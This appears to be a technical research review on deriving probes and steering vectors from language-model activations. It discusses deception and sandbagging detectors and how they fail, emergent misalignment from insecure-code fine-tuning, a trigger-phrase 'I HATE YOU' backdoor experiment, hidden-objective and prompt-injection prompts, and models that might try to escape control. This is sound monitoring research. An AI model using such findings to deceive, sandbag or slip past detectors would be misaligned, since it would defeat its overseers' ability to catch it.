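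To measure how much the requests alone could explain, Jalal-Kamali used a probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a far smaller model that read the same requests but had written none of the answers. The probe still predicted the larger model's derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which gives it about 60% of the larger model's advantage over guessing. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the requests that led to derails are more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The remaining 14 points might reflect the larger model's own inclination, but Jalal-Kamali grants that part of the gap may come from a larger model reading the same request in more detail.

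The direction influences the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali computed it as a difference of means from half of the requests and tested it while Llama answered the other half. Adding the direction raised derails from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it reduced them to zero. Removing it from every layer cut derails from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 with the halves swapped. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

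These experiments don't separate the two explanations, though, because a direction that represented "this request is ambiguous" should also produce clarifying questions when added and suppress them when removed. The confound is probably one of the causes of the behaviour, so it is less of an error than a leaked instruction would be. It may be acceptable for predicting derails, but not for learning how the model represents its decision to ask a question.

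The same problem is likely wherever some questions bring out a behaviour more readily than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training gave more misaligned answers to some test questions than to others. Sorting such answers into harmful and harmless would partly sort the questions by topic.

Averaging over many questions helps with this when every condition has the same questions, but does not fix it when each group has its own. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also records at the last prompt token, and compares system prompts by averaging over a common set of questions. It then measures behaviour on a separate set, so the content of particular questions can't create a correlation between the two measurements.

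### Pairing answers to the same question

A better remedy is to sample several answers to each question and compare only answers to the same question. Suppose the model flatters a poet in three answers out of ten. Subtracting the average activation for the other seven from the average for those three removes the effect of the poem, since all ten answers have the same prompt. Averaging these differences over many poems gives the direction.

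This works only on response tokens. The activation at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt, so it is identical for all ten answers and the difference there is zero. Jalal-Kamali's probe, which uses the activation at that position, could not have used pairs.

Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, use pairing on problems whose answers a program can check. Their aim is to make a model try more varied solutions during training. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the method matches correct attempts one-to-one with incorrect ones. It then replays each full prompt and response through the model, takes response means and subtracts within each pair. If six attempts succeed and two fail, the problem gives two pairs. If all eight succeed, it gives none. (This isn't a pure default condition, because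 once training is under way the model writes three quarters of the attempts while being steered. The replay itself has no steering.)

The chance that a question yields a pair depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If its rate on that question is $p$ and the model gives $n$ independent answers, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

$$1 - p^{n} - (1-p)^{n}.$$

With eight answers, the chance of getting both flattering and non-flattering ones is 99% when $p$ is one half, but 4% when $p$ is 0.5%. The pairs therefore come mostly from questions on which the model often gives both kinds of answer, and a direction built from them may not represent the model's activations on questions where it nearly always flatters.

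Pairing also does not remove the other differences between the answers. Flattering verdicts on a poem may be shorter than critical ones and contain more exclamation marks, and the difference between their mean activations will reflect both. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses, with each pair responding to the same prompt. It warns that this direction may also encode differences in content or style, so it does not treat the direction as a direct measure of misalignment.

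### What rare behaviour costs

The expected number of answers needed to collect $k$ examples of a behaviour that occurs at rate $p$ is $k/p$. For 200 examples of something the model does in 0.5% of responses, that is

$$\frac{200}{0.005} = 40{,}000.$$

A run of that size would give 200 examples on average, but it could give fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 200, a researcher should plan for about 45,000.

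A rate of 0.5% is realistic. When Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With a role-based jailbreak, they did so 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. At these rates, collecting 200 harmful answers would take about 4,400 to 40,000 samples without the jailbreak and about 230 to 310 with it.

Still, generating 40,000 answers is feasible, since the roles in the Assistant Axis study alone required 275 × 1,200 = 330,000 responses per model. Labelling is likely to be the bigger problem. Suppose a judge correctly flags all 200 real cases but also flags 1% of the other 39,800 answers. That adds 398 false cases, so two thirds of the flagged answers don't show the behaviour. The part of the difference of means due to the behaviour shrinks to about a third of the size it would have with correct labels, and the direction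 also includes whatever caused the false flags.

Lu and colleagues' judge for harmful answers agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. That is accurate enough to measure a rate of 65% or more, but if the judge disagreed with a human nearly as often on ordinary answers, the disagreements would far outnumber real cases of a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of them. A second, stricter check of only the flagged answers would solve much of this, and it is practical because only 598 of the 40,000 answers in the example are flagged.

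Choosing the right questions also reduces the number of samples needed. If the average of 0.5% comes from one question in ten, on which the model misbehaves 5% of the time, sampling only those questions takes 4,000 answers. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a scheme that could find them, although it is meant for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model answers every problem a few times, problems with at least one correct answer drop out, and sampling continues on the rest up to a fixed number of rounds. If questions instead dropped out once an answer showed the behaviour, the same procedure would stop a few easily triggered questions from supplying most of the examples.

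Concentrating on questions that tend to elicit the behaviour makes the question confound worse if the comparison answers come from other questions, because differences in activations can then reflect the questions rather than the behaviour. The comparison answers can come from the same questions, since even at a rate of 5% these produce 19 ordinary answers for every example of the behaviour.

### Training the behaviour into the weights

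Researchers can avoid both the instruction and the long wait by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They then removed the code, put a fixed system message before each request, and fed the resulting prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original.

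The steering vector is the average difference between the two models:

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\bar h^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{original}}(x_i)\right],$$

where $\bar h^{\ell}(x_i)$ is the average activation over the tokens of prompt $x_i$. Unlike the response means in most of the studies above, these averages include no response at all. The vector therefore reflects how fine-tuning changed the model's processing of coding requests, before either model answers.

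Even so, adding it to the original model produced harmful answers on other subjects. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests, the original model gave answers that were both harmful and coherent to none of the requests, the steered model to 23.3% and the fine-tuned model to 19.8%. On a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, the figures were zero, 35.3% and 28.7%.

Both models read the same tokens, so no difference in the prompt can enter the vector, but everything else that the training changed can. Insecure-code training teaches a model about security holes, but it also teaches it to write code when asked for something, and any fine-tuning may have its own effects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that such differences reveal what the training was about. When they added the differences to a model's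 activations, the model generated text related to the training domain.

Cao and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 to 100 for programming content that the request did not call for. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned model averaged 40 and the original model steered with the vector averaged 11, so steering still carried over some of the programming content, but less than fine-tuning did.

They also ran a control for the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. They trained another copy of the model on 6,000 examples of secure code, built a vector in the same way and added it at the same strength and layers. The steered model gave no harmful answers on either benchmark, and nearly all of its answers were coherent. So training on code is not enough by itself to produce a vector with this effect, though the evidence comes from a single training run on secure code.

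The control model, trained on secure code, gave coherent harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15% of those in HEx-PHI, although steering with its vector produced none. Whatever made the model less safe was either absent from its average activations on coding prompts or present in a form that steering could not reproduce. A vector from this design can therefore miss a behaviour that the trained model has.

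Subtracting the secure-code vector from the insecure-code vector would cancel what the two kinds of training have in common, much as using opposed system prompts cancels the effect of having an instruction. The result would still mix any general tendency to cause harm with the specific programming mistakes in the insecure examples.

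## What changes when a finished response is fed back through the model?

Cao and colleagues kept the prompt out of their vector by giving two models the same tokens. Teacher forcing gives similar control with a single model, because the researcher can choose which prompt comes before a finished response. If the prompt and the tokens are the same, the model's activations are the same whether it is reading the response or writing it.

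### Writing and replaying a response

The term "teacher forcing" comes from training. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses it for training a model on real values rather than its own predictions. Developers training a language model give it the true earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have chosen others. Researchers who collect activations feed in an existing response the same way, but without updating the model's weights.

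During generation, the model picks one token at a time and processes each before picking the next. In a teacher-forced pass, the model processes the whole response at once. Later tokens don't affect the activations at earlier ones, because attention runs only from left to right. This rule is called causal masking, as in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). The activation $h(\ell, t; P, y_{\le t})$ is therefore the same whether the model generated the tokens $y_{\le t}$ or the researcher supplied them. For example, in "Your poem is a triumph", the vector at "is" is the same whether the model is about to choose "a" or the researcher has already supplied it.

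At every position, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Generation then samples a token from those probabilities, a step that teacher forcing skips. The activation at "is" therefore reflects what the model would likely write next given the prompt in the context, even if a different word follows.

In practice the two can differ slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Generation software usually caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, which changes that order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on maths problems with and without the cache. With 16-bit numbers, the two runs produced different text in all 31,500 comparisons, even when the model always took the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed in 600 examples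 per model, as expected if the two procedures are mathematically the same.

The 100% figure is less of a concern for replay because it describes free generation, where a single different token leads the two runs to produce different texts. A replay fixes the tokens, so a rounding error can't grow in that way. Chodavarapu and Xu also report large differences between activations early in generation, but most of the runs had already diverged at the first generated token, so many of these comparisons are probably between activations for different words.

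Reinforcement learning provides a closer test, because one program generates the answers and another runs teacher-forced passes over them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to the same tokens. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, stayed around 0.001 in a stable training run, with occasional spikes. It was exactly zero once both programs did their arithmetic in the same order. The test didn't compare activations directly, but the model computes the probabilities from its last-layer activations, so a mismatch in those activations would normally change the probabilities too.

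The software that serves the model can also introduce differences. Thinking Machines Lab found that the number of requests a server handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers. The team gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts that shared the same first 102 tokens. Researchers who generate with one program and record with another can check for such differences by comparing the token probabilities from the two.

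Bigger discrepancies arise when the replay changes the tokens. A model might generate "triumph" as two tokens, "tri" and "umph", although the tokenizer would encode the finished word as one. If the researcher saves the response as text and tokenizes it again, the model receives a different sequence from the one it generated. Saving the token IDs avoids this.

Rebuilding the conversation can also change the chat template, for instance by adding or dropping Qwen3's empty thinking block. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* keeps the thinking setting the same throughout, because mixing the two settings changes the activations. If the model was steered while writing an answer, as in Zeng and colleagues' training runs, replaying it without steering also gives different activations on the same tokens.

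Some studies treat generation and replay as separate tests. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies the same probe direction "live", while the model generates, and in "replay", on a static pass over the finished response. The two scores should be the same if the prompt, tokens and averaging all match. A gap would mean that one of these had changed, rather than that the model processes text differently when generating it.

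What matters, then, is whose text the researcher feeds in and which prompt comes before it.

### Removing the instruction before the second pass

A researcher can generate a flattering answer with an instruction to flatter, then feed it back through the model under the default prompt. They can then subtract the activation for the plain answer under the same prompt, so that neither context contains the instruction. Recording each answer under both prompts helps show what this removes from the difference.

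Let $v$ be a direction of length one that is supposed to represent flattery, and let

$$m_{ab} = v^{\top}\,\bar h(\ell;\, P_b,\, y_a),$$

averaged over many questions. This is how far the response mean extends along $v$. The first subscript gives the writing prompt and the second the recording prompt, with $F$ for the instruction to flatter and $0$ for the default. Suppose the four averages are as follows (the numbers are invented).

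| | Recorded with the instruction | Recorded under the default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Written with the instruction** | $m_{FF} = 5.0$ | $m_{F0} = 3.2$ |
| **Written under the default prompt** | $m_{0F} = 2.4$ | $m_{00} = 1.0$ |

The usual comparison, top left minus bottom right, gives $5.0 - 1.0 = 4.0$. Adding and subtracting $m_{F0}$ splits this total into two parts:

$$m_{FF} - m_{00} = \underbrace{(m_{F0} - m_{00})}_{\text{text: } 2.2} + \underbrace{(m_{FF} - m_{F0})}_{\text{prompt: } 1.8}.$$

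The text part compares two answers under the default prompt, and the prompt part compares two prompts in front of the flattering answer. One could equally add and subtract $m_{0F}$:

$$m_{FF} - m_{00} = \underbrace{(m_{FF} - m_{0F})}_{\text{text: } 2.6} + \underbrace{(m_{0F} - m_{00})}_{\text{prompt: } 1.4}.$$

Now the text part compares the answers with the instruction in the context, and the prompt part compares the prompts in front of the plain answer. The two splits disagree by the interaction,

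$$m_{FF} - m_{F0} - m_{0F} + m_{00} = 0.4.$$

In this example, the instruction moves the activations further when the answer follows it (1.8) than when the answer doesn't (1.4). The rough sum used for the instructed recipe doesn't account for this difference, because it only adds the effect of the instruction to the effect of the words.

No order is correct in general, but one may be best for a given purpose. A flattery detector will run on conversations that contain no instruction to flatter, so the text part under the default prompt, 2.2, is more relevant. Someone who wants a single summary can average the two orders, which gives 2.4 for the text and 1.6 for the prompt. Reporting all four cells is safer, since readers can then work out any split they need.

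The same identities hold for whole vectors, because they involve only addition and subtraction. Projections also depend on the direction $v$. If the researcher computes $v$ from the same answers used to measure the projections, chance differences between those answers influence $v$ and inflate the total. Computing $v$ from a separate set of answers avoids this.

The extra computation is modest. Filling the table takes two sets of generated answers and four sets of recordings, and a teacher-forced pass is much faster than generation because the model processes all the tokens at once.

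Without the two off-policy cells, even a large difference in activations can be hard to interpret. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise which step of a maths solution Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had reached. One prompt told the model to label its steps, and another only told it to think step by step. Activations under the two prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.41. Probes trained on the labelled solutions still worked on the free-form ones, with best-layer accuracies between 0.83 and 0.93, compared with an average of 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

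Both the prompt and the text changed between those conditions, so the 0.41 could come from either. Replaying the free-form solutions after the prompt that asks for labels would help separate the two effects. The model used step labels without being asked in 64.5% of these solutions, so many of them would fit that prompt.

### What the instruction leaves behind

The text part differs from the behaviour because the model wrote the flattering answer in response to an instruction, and the answer may still show this after the instruction is removed. Some answers restate the instruction, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found. Others may reveal it through vocabulary or length. When the model reads gushing praise under a default prompt, it might also represent the possibility that somebody asked for it. All of these effects would contribute to the 3.2 in the example.

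Removing the instruction also makes the flattering answer less probable. "Triumph" may be a likely next word under the flattery prompt but an unlikely one under the default prompt, where "good start" might be more likely. The plain answer remains probable because the model wrote it under the default prompt. The text part therefore compares an improbable answer with a probable one, and a direction fitted to that comparison may partly represent how improbable the text is.

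Researchers can measure this with the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. For one answer, the average difference per token between the two prompts is

$$d(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid P_F, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid P_0, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The passes that record the activations also produce these probabilities, so the comparison needs no further computation. Suppose a flattering answer has 40 tokens, with an average log-probability per token of −0.8 under the instruction and −1.3 under the default prompt. Then $d(y)$ is 0.5, and the typical token's probability falls from 45% with the instruction to 27% without it. The difference over the whole answer is $40 \times 0.5 = 20$, so the answer is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely with the instruction as without it.

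A single answer can have a negative $d(y)$ if it suits the default prompt better. But the total difference $T\,d(y)$, averaged over answers sampled under the instruction, is the KL divergence from one prompt's distribution of answers to the other's, which is never negative. Replayed instructed answers will therefore be less probable on average under the default prompt, unless the instruction had no effect on what the model writes. (A judge that discards some of the answers can shift this average.) The difference also varies by token. "Your", "poem" and "is" may be about equally likely under both prompts, with most of the gap at "triumph", so it helps to look at the tokens separately.

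A known concern is that lie detectors may react to unexpected text rather than to lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a test that makes lies more probable than honest answers. The user asks simple factual questions, supplies the right answer each time, and awards a point for every incorrect reply. After many rounds of incorrect replies, the user asks whether 11 is a prime number, and the false answer, "No", is now more probable than "Yes". The researchers compared log-likelihoods and confirmed that the lie was more probable than the honest answer in every example. A detector that only flagged improbable text would therefore flag the honest answers and miss the lies.

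A similar control would work for replayed answers. The researcher could select flattering answers that are about as probable under the default prompt as the plain ones, and check whether the activations still differ. The selected answers would probably be milder than the other flattering answers, so a smaller difference would be hard to interpret. But if the difference disappeared, that would be a clear warning that it may have reflected how improbable the answers were rather than how flattering they were.

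Another option is to replay answers written under an unrelated instruction, such as one to write like a sea captain. Those answers would be improbable under the default prompt without being flattering. If they also scored high on the flattery direction, the direction would probably be tracking how improbable the text is, or whether the model had been following an instruction when it wrote the text.

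### One text under two prompts

Researchers can also keep the response the same and change only the prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) to build a probe for deception. The user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both versions, the researchers supply the same reply, "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth." They trained the probe to distinguish the activations from the two versions.

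*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* studies this method, known as an instruction-pair probe, in detail. Each of its training sets contains about 200 true and false factual statements. The researchers placed each statement after an honest system prompt and again after a dishonest one, recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the response tokens, and trained a logistic regression to predict which prompt preceded the statement. For the main probes, they averaged the activations over all the response tokens except the last five.

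Since the statement is the same under both prompts, its own contribution to the difference in activations is exactly zero. Everything the probe can learn comes from the prompt, either directly or through its interaction with the statement. The statement's topic, style, length and truth can't predict the label.

Dropping the last five tokens partly addresses the interaction. After "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet read whether the sentence ends in "largest" or "smallest". The ending "largest" makes the statement true, which fits the honest prompt and clashes with the dishonest one, and a probe could learn to detect that clash. Without the ending, the probe has to rely on how the prompt has prepared the model to continue.

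The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens, and tested how well each detected deception in answers the model had written itself. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC between probes. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, with 23.6% left over. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

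The 70.6% attributed to the prompt is a share of the variation in performance between probes, not of the variation in the activations. It also depends on how varied the prompts were, and a set of near-synonyms would presumably have given a smaller share.

One of the five token choices used only those that the chat template adds. The low figure for token choice therefore means that, on average, it made little difference whether the probe used any tokens from the statement. That is plausible if the probe mainly detects an effect of the prompt that is present throughout the response.

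*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular lies. The training data can't be used to separate that intent from a representation of the instruction, because the labels for intent and instruction match in every example. Results depended heavily on the kind of deception. With the default pair of prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset where the model was explicitly told to lie. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it knows, the AUROC for known facts was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Training on a pair of prompts about being dishonest under pressure raised it to 0.697, although the researchers chose that pair after seeing the test results.

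Jayabahu ran a related control in the game about a secret bit, replacing the model's own answers with inserted responses of several tokens that never state a value for the bit. None of these responses is a lie under either instruction, but probes on the averaged activations still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one. A high AUROC for separating the instructions is therefore not evidence of lie detection by itself.

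A fixed text can also help when comparing models with different weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* is about activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To give the oracles models to read, the researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". In one condition, the user always asked, "Give me a hint about your secret word," and the researchers supplied a neutral reply such as "I understand" or "Okay, got it." They recorded the activations on the reply in a single teacher-forced pass.

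Because the models all read the same prompt and replies, any information about the word has to come from the fine-tuning. A probe that chose between the five words and the unmodified model was right every time at all three layers tested, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When the models wrote their own hints, accuracy was between 99.6% and 99.9%. So the words of a hint were not necessary for the probe to succeed.

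This result does not establish that the activations on "I understand" represent the word "leaf". Fixing the text and the prompt rules out differences in either as an explanation. But the same fine-tuned copies supplied both the training and the test examples, so the probe might have learned to recognise each copy by some other effect of fine-tuning. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* acknowledges this limitation. Testing the probe on copies left out of its training would be a stronger check.

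### Text that the model did not write

A researcher may also replay text from another model, a person or a different prompt, as Lu and colleagues did when they reran chat-model responses through a base model. *Probe Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes something similar with two stages of the same model. The team wanted to know which training examples had caused a change in behaviour between a version of OLMo 2 7B and its successor. The successor had been further trained with DPO, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

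The team took prompts to which the two versions responded differently and ran both responses through the earlier version. They computed the behaviour vector by subtracting the response mean for the earlier version's response from that for the later version's. The prompt and the recording model are the same for both, so only the response text differs. However, the earlier version wrote only one of the responses, so the vector may reflect how unexpected the later version's response was as well as the behaviour in it.

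Forced text is especially attractive when the behaviour is dangerous. Developers probably won't want to keep using a model that has often tried to escape their control, so they will have few natural examples on which to train a probe. They could instead write examples of the behaviour, feed them through the model as if it had produced them, and record the activations. A small, informal experiment with Qwen2.5 tested how well this works, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous behaviour.

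The system prompt told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions in one sentence, and to add "I HATE YOU" at the end if the question contained a trigger phrase. The experimenter collected three kinds of response:

- ordinary answers to questions without the trigger
- ordinary answers to questions without the trigger, with "I HATE YOU" pasted on the end
- answers to questions with the trigger, where the model had added "I HATE YOU" itself

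The experimenter recorded all the answers by teacher forcing. They trained a probe to separate ordinary answers from ones with a pasted insult, then tested whether it could separate ordinary answers from ones in which the model had produced the insult itself. The experimenter then replaced up to 30 of the 313 pasted examples with self-generated ones and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

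When the activations were averaged over the whole response, the probe was perfect without any self-generated examples, because it only had to detect the words "I HATE YOU". When they were averaged over the first five tokens, adding pasted examples made the probe worse. A probe trained on five ordinary and five self-generated hostile answers did better than one trained on 313 ordinary answers, 308 pasted ones and five self-generated ones.

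Because of causal masking, the insult at the end of the response can't affect the activations at the start. The first five tokens of a pasted example are therefore just the start of an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt. At those positions, 308 of the 313 examples labelled hostile (98%) were ordinary examples with the wrong label. Only the five self-generated examples contained anything for the probe to learn.

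The probe may have learned from those five to detect the model preparing to add the insult, which is what a developer would want. But the trigger phrase was also in the context for every self-generated insult and for none of the ordinary answers, so the probe could have learned to detect the trigger instead. Forced text helps least at the early tokens, which are the most useful ones for catching a behaviour before it happens.

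In a second version, the trigger told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer confidently but incorrectly. The forced examples were wrong answers that the model had written when directly asked for them, replayed without that request or the trigger. Averaging activations over the whole response again gave a perfect probe at the final layer with no self-generated examples. This surprised the experimenter because the responses had no fixed phrase to detect. In both versions, adding a few self-generated examples modestly improved probes that were not already perfect.

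Text from elsewhere causes another problem if the two groups have different authors. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% interval 82% to 94%) in an evaluation that mixed several models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

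The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. They could even tell one model's honest answers from another's. Deception had still left some detectable signal, since a different method, based on whether a model's answers stay consistent across contexts, caught 67% of cases with a 5% false alarm rate.

These detectors use embeddings, vectors that summarise a text, rather than the activations of the model under study, so the collapse might be smaller or larger for activation probes. But activations on a response also reflect its wording, so the same confound can arise whenever flattering answers come from one model and plain answers from another. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing answers from the same model, controlling for whether the answers are correct, and checking that a detector does not separate two sets of honest answers. A researcher who replays borrowed text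 can easily run the last check by recording activations on ordinary answers from both sources.

Using a model's own text avoids the authorship problem but may not be enough for a good detector. Anthropic tested whether lie detectors fail on new kinds of lies because they learn from off-policy text, which the model would not have written itself. It got open models to lie in their own words across 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. This suggests that off-policy text was not the only reason for the failures, though the evidence is indirect here because the detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes.

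### Comparing the methods

Each method below compares two sets of activations. "Mixed" means that the comparison can't separate the listed influences without a further control.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers and default answers, each under its own prompt | Questions and model | Text and prompt | The behaviour, the style of the answers, the content of the instruction and the presence of an instruction |
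| Answers under opposed instructions, each under its own prompt | Questions, model and the presence of an instruction | Text and the content of the instruction | The behaviour, the style of the answers and the content of the instruction |
| Default answers with and without the behaviour, paired by question | Prompt and model | Text | The behaviour and the style and length of the answers |
| Instructed answers replayed under the default prompt, and default answers | Prompt and model | Text | The behaviour, traces of the instruction in the wording, and how improbable the text is |
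| One fixed text after two different instructions | Text and model | Prompt | A readiness to show the behaviour and a representation of the instruction |
| One fixed text and prompt in differently trained models | Text and prompt | Model weights | The trained behaviour and every other effect of the training |
| The model's own answers and another author's, under one prompt | Prompt and recording model | Text and author | The behaviour, the author's style, and how improbable the text is |
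| The model's own answers with and without a pasted ending | Prompt, model and all tokens before the ending | The ending | The behaviour and the particular words pasted in; before the ending there is no difference to detect |

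## How much of the instruction can be read from the response tokens?

When researchers record a response's activations under the prompt that produced it, the instruction can affect them through attention to the prompt and through the words it led the model to write. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues means that, in principle, a single response vector identifies the whole prompt. But their algorithm for recovering the text works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation. It therefore needs the activations at every position, including those in the prompt, which a response mean leaves out.

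Gressel and colleagues trained PRISM to list the instructions in a prompt from the response's activations alone. It gives a better idea of what someone could recover in practice.

### Recovering a list of instructions

Gressel and colleagues want to monitor AI agents, which may pick up instructions from documents or web pages that their users never read. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-9B answers a prompt, and PRISM then receives only the layer 16 residual stream for the last 128 tokens of the response. PRISM uses the same Qwen weights with small trainable additions. A learned matrix converts each of the 128 vectors into a form that can stand in for an input token, and PRISM then writes a bulleted list of instructions.

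The training set had about 280,000 prompts, mostly ordinary chat requests. Qwen extracted a list of instructions from each one, and a manual check of 180 entries found 176 correct. PRISM first learned to reproduce these lists. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded complete lists and penalised invented entries.

If $I$ is the list of instructions in the prompt and $\hat I$ is PRISM's list, the two main measures are

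$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{entries of } I \text{ with a match in } \hat I}{|I|}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{entries of } \hat I \text{ with no match in } I}{|\hat I|}.$$

Suppose a prompt tells the model to praise a poem, mention its rhymes, stay under 100 words and not reveal that anyone asked for kindness. If PRISM lists the first three instructions and adds one about writing in French, its coverage is 3/4 and its hallucination rate is 1/4.

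The judge is more lenient about invented entries than the formula suggests. It accepts any entry that the prompt or the response supports, and it accepts a wrong detail if the prompt contains an instruction of that kind. If the prompt sets a different word limit, the entry "stay under 50 words" would lose some coverage but would not count as a hallucination. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean the details are right.

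The test set has 1,000 prompts in four equal groups:

- benign prompts, each with one ordinary task
- prompts with behavioural constraints, such as a role, a style or a format
- hidden objectives, where the model has a covert goal, such as steering users towards a product, and instructions to conceal it
- adversarial prompts, where a document or email contains an injected command

Gressel and colleagues wrote the last two groups themselves and kept only prompts on which Qwen followed the covert or injected instruction.

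PRISM's average coverage was 0.767, with a hallucination rate of 0.020. Four training runs with different random seeds gave coverage between 0.761 and 0.771, and the main run's coverage was 0.735 when scored with a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Gressel and colleagues also retrained two earlier methods for describing activations in words on the same model. LatentQA's coverage was 0.442 and Activation Oracles' was 0.536, mostly because they summarised the main task and missed the other instructions.

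PRISM did less well on other models, with an average coverage of 0.709 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.617 on Ministral-3-8B. On Ministral it found only 37% of the instructions in the hidden-objective prompts. Even on Qwen it missed more than a third of these instructions, although it found 84% of the covert goals.

### How much comes from the wording?

Many instructions are easy to guess from the response. Someone who reads "Your poem is a triumph" may suspect a request for praise without seeing any activations. A system that describes activations could make the same guess by first working out the response text from the activations.

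In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such systems, including the method behind LatentQA, and found that this is a real concern. The questions asked for facts such as which currency a country uses. Given only the original text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 64% of them correctly, the same as the LatentQA method did from activations. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text alone gave 68% and the LatentQA method 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate on most of the tasks.

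As a similar check, Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the response text and asked it for the instructions. They also kept the response fixed and changed what its tokens could attend to. In one condition, no response token could attend to the prompt. In another, they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder but kept the system prompt. The table gives the coverage in each case.

| | Benign | Behavioural constraints | Hidden objectives | Adversarial prompts | Average |
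|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, normal context | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| PRISM, attention to the prompt blocked | 0.930 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| PRISM, user's message replaced | 0.834 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.387 | 0.443 |
| GPT-5.5, response text only | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

When attention to the instruction is blocked, the activations can reflect only the words of the response. PRISM still kept 70% of its coverage, so most of what it recovers, and nearly all of it on benign prompts, is available from the response's wording.

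GPT-5.5 did better on average than PRISM with attention blocked, so PRISM misses some of what the wording reveals. Long lists may have helped GPT-5.5, since a longer list is more likely to include the right instruction, and the scoring penalised its answers to benign prompts heavily for length. But with the normal context, PRISM beat GPT-5.5 in every group. The biggest gap, 0.317, was on behavioural constraints, which often leave little trace in the text. If a response never mentions price, a reader can't tell whether the prompt ruled the subject out.

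The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the prompt that the response's wording doesn't reveal, but it is hard to say how much. PRISM trained only on activations from normal contexts, so part of its drop in performance under the two interventions may come from unfamiliar input. The results for hidden objectives suggest this. Coverage was lower when the user's message was replaced than when the response tokens couldn't attend to any of the prompt, even though the replacement left the system prompt, which typically states the covert goal in these examples, in the context. Gressel and colleagues treat both interventions as robustness tests, not as a precise way to separate the two sources of information. Training a new interpreter on each kind of activation would make the comparison fairer.

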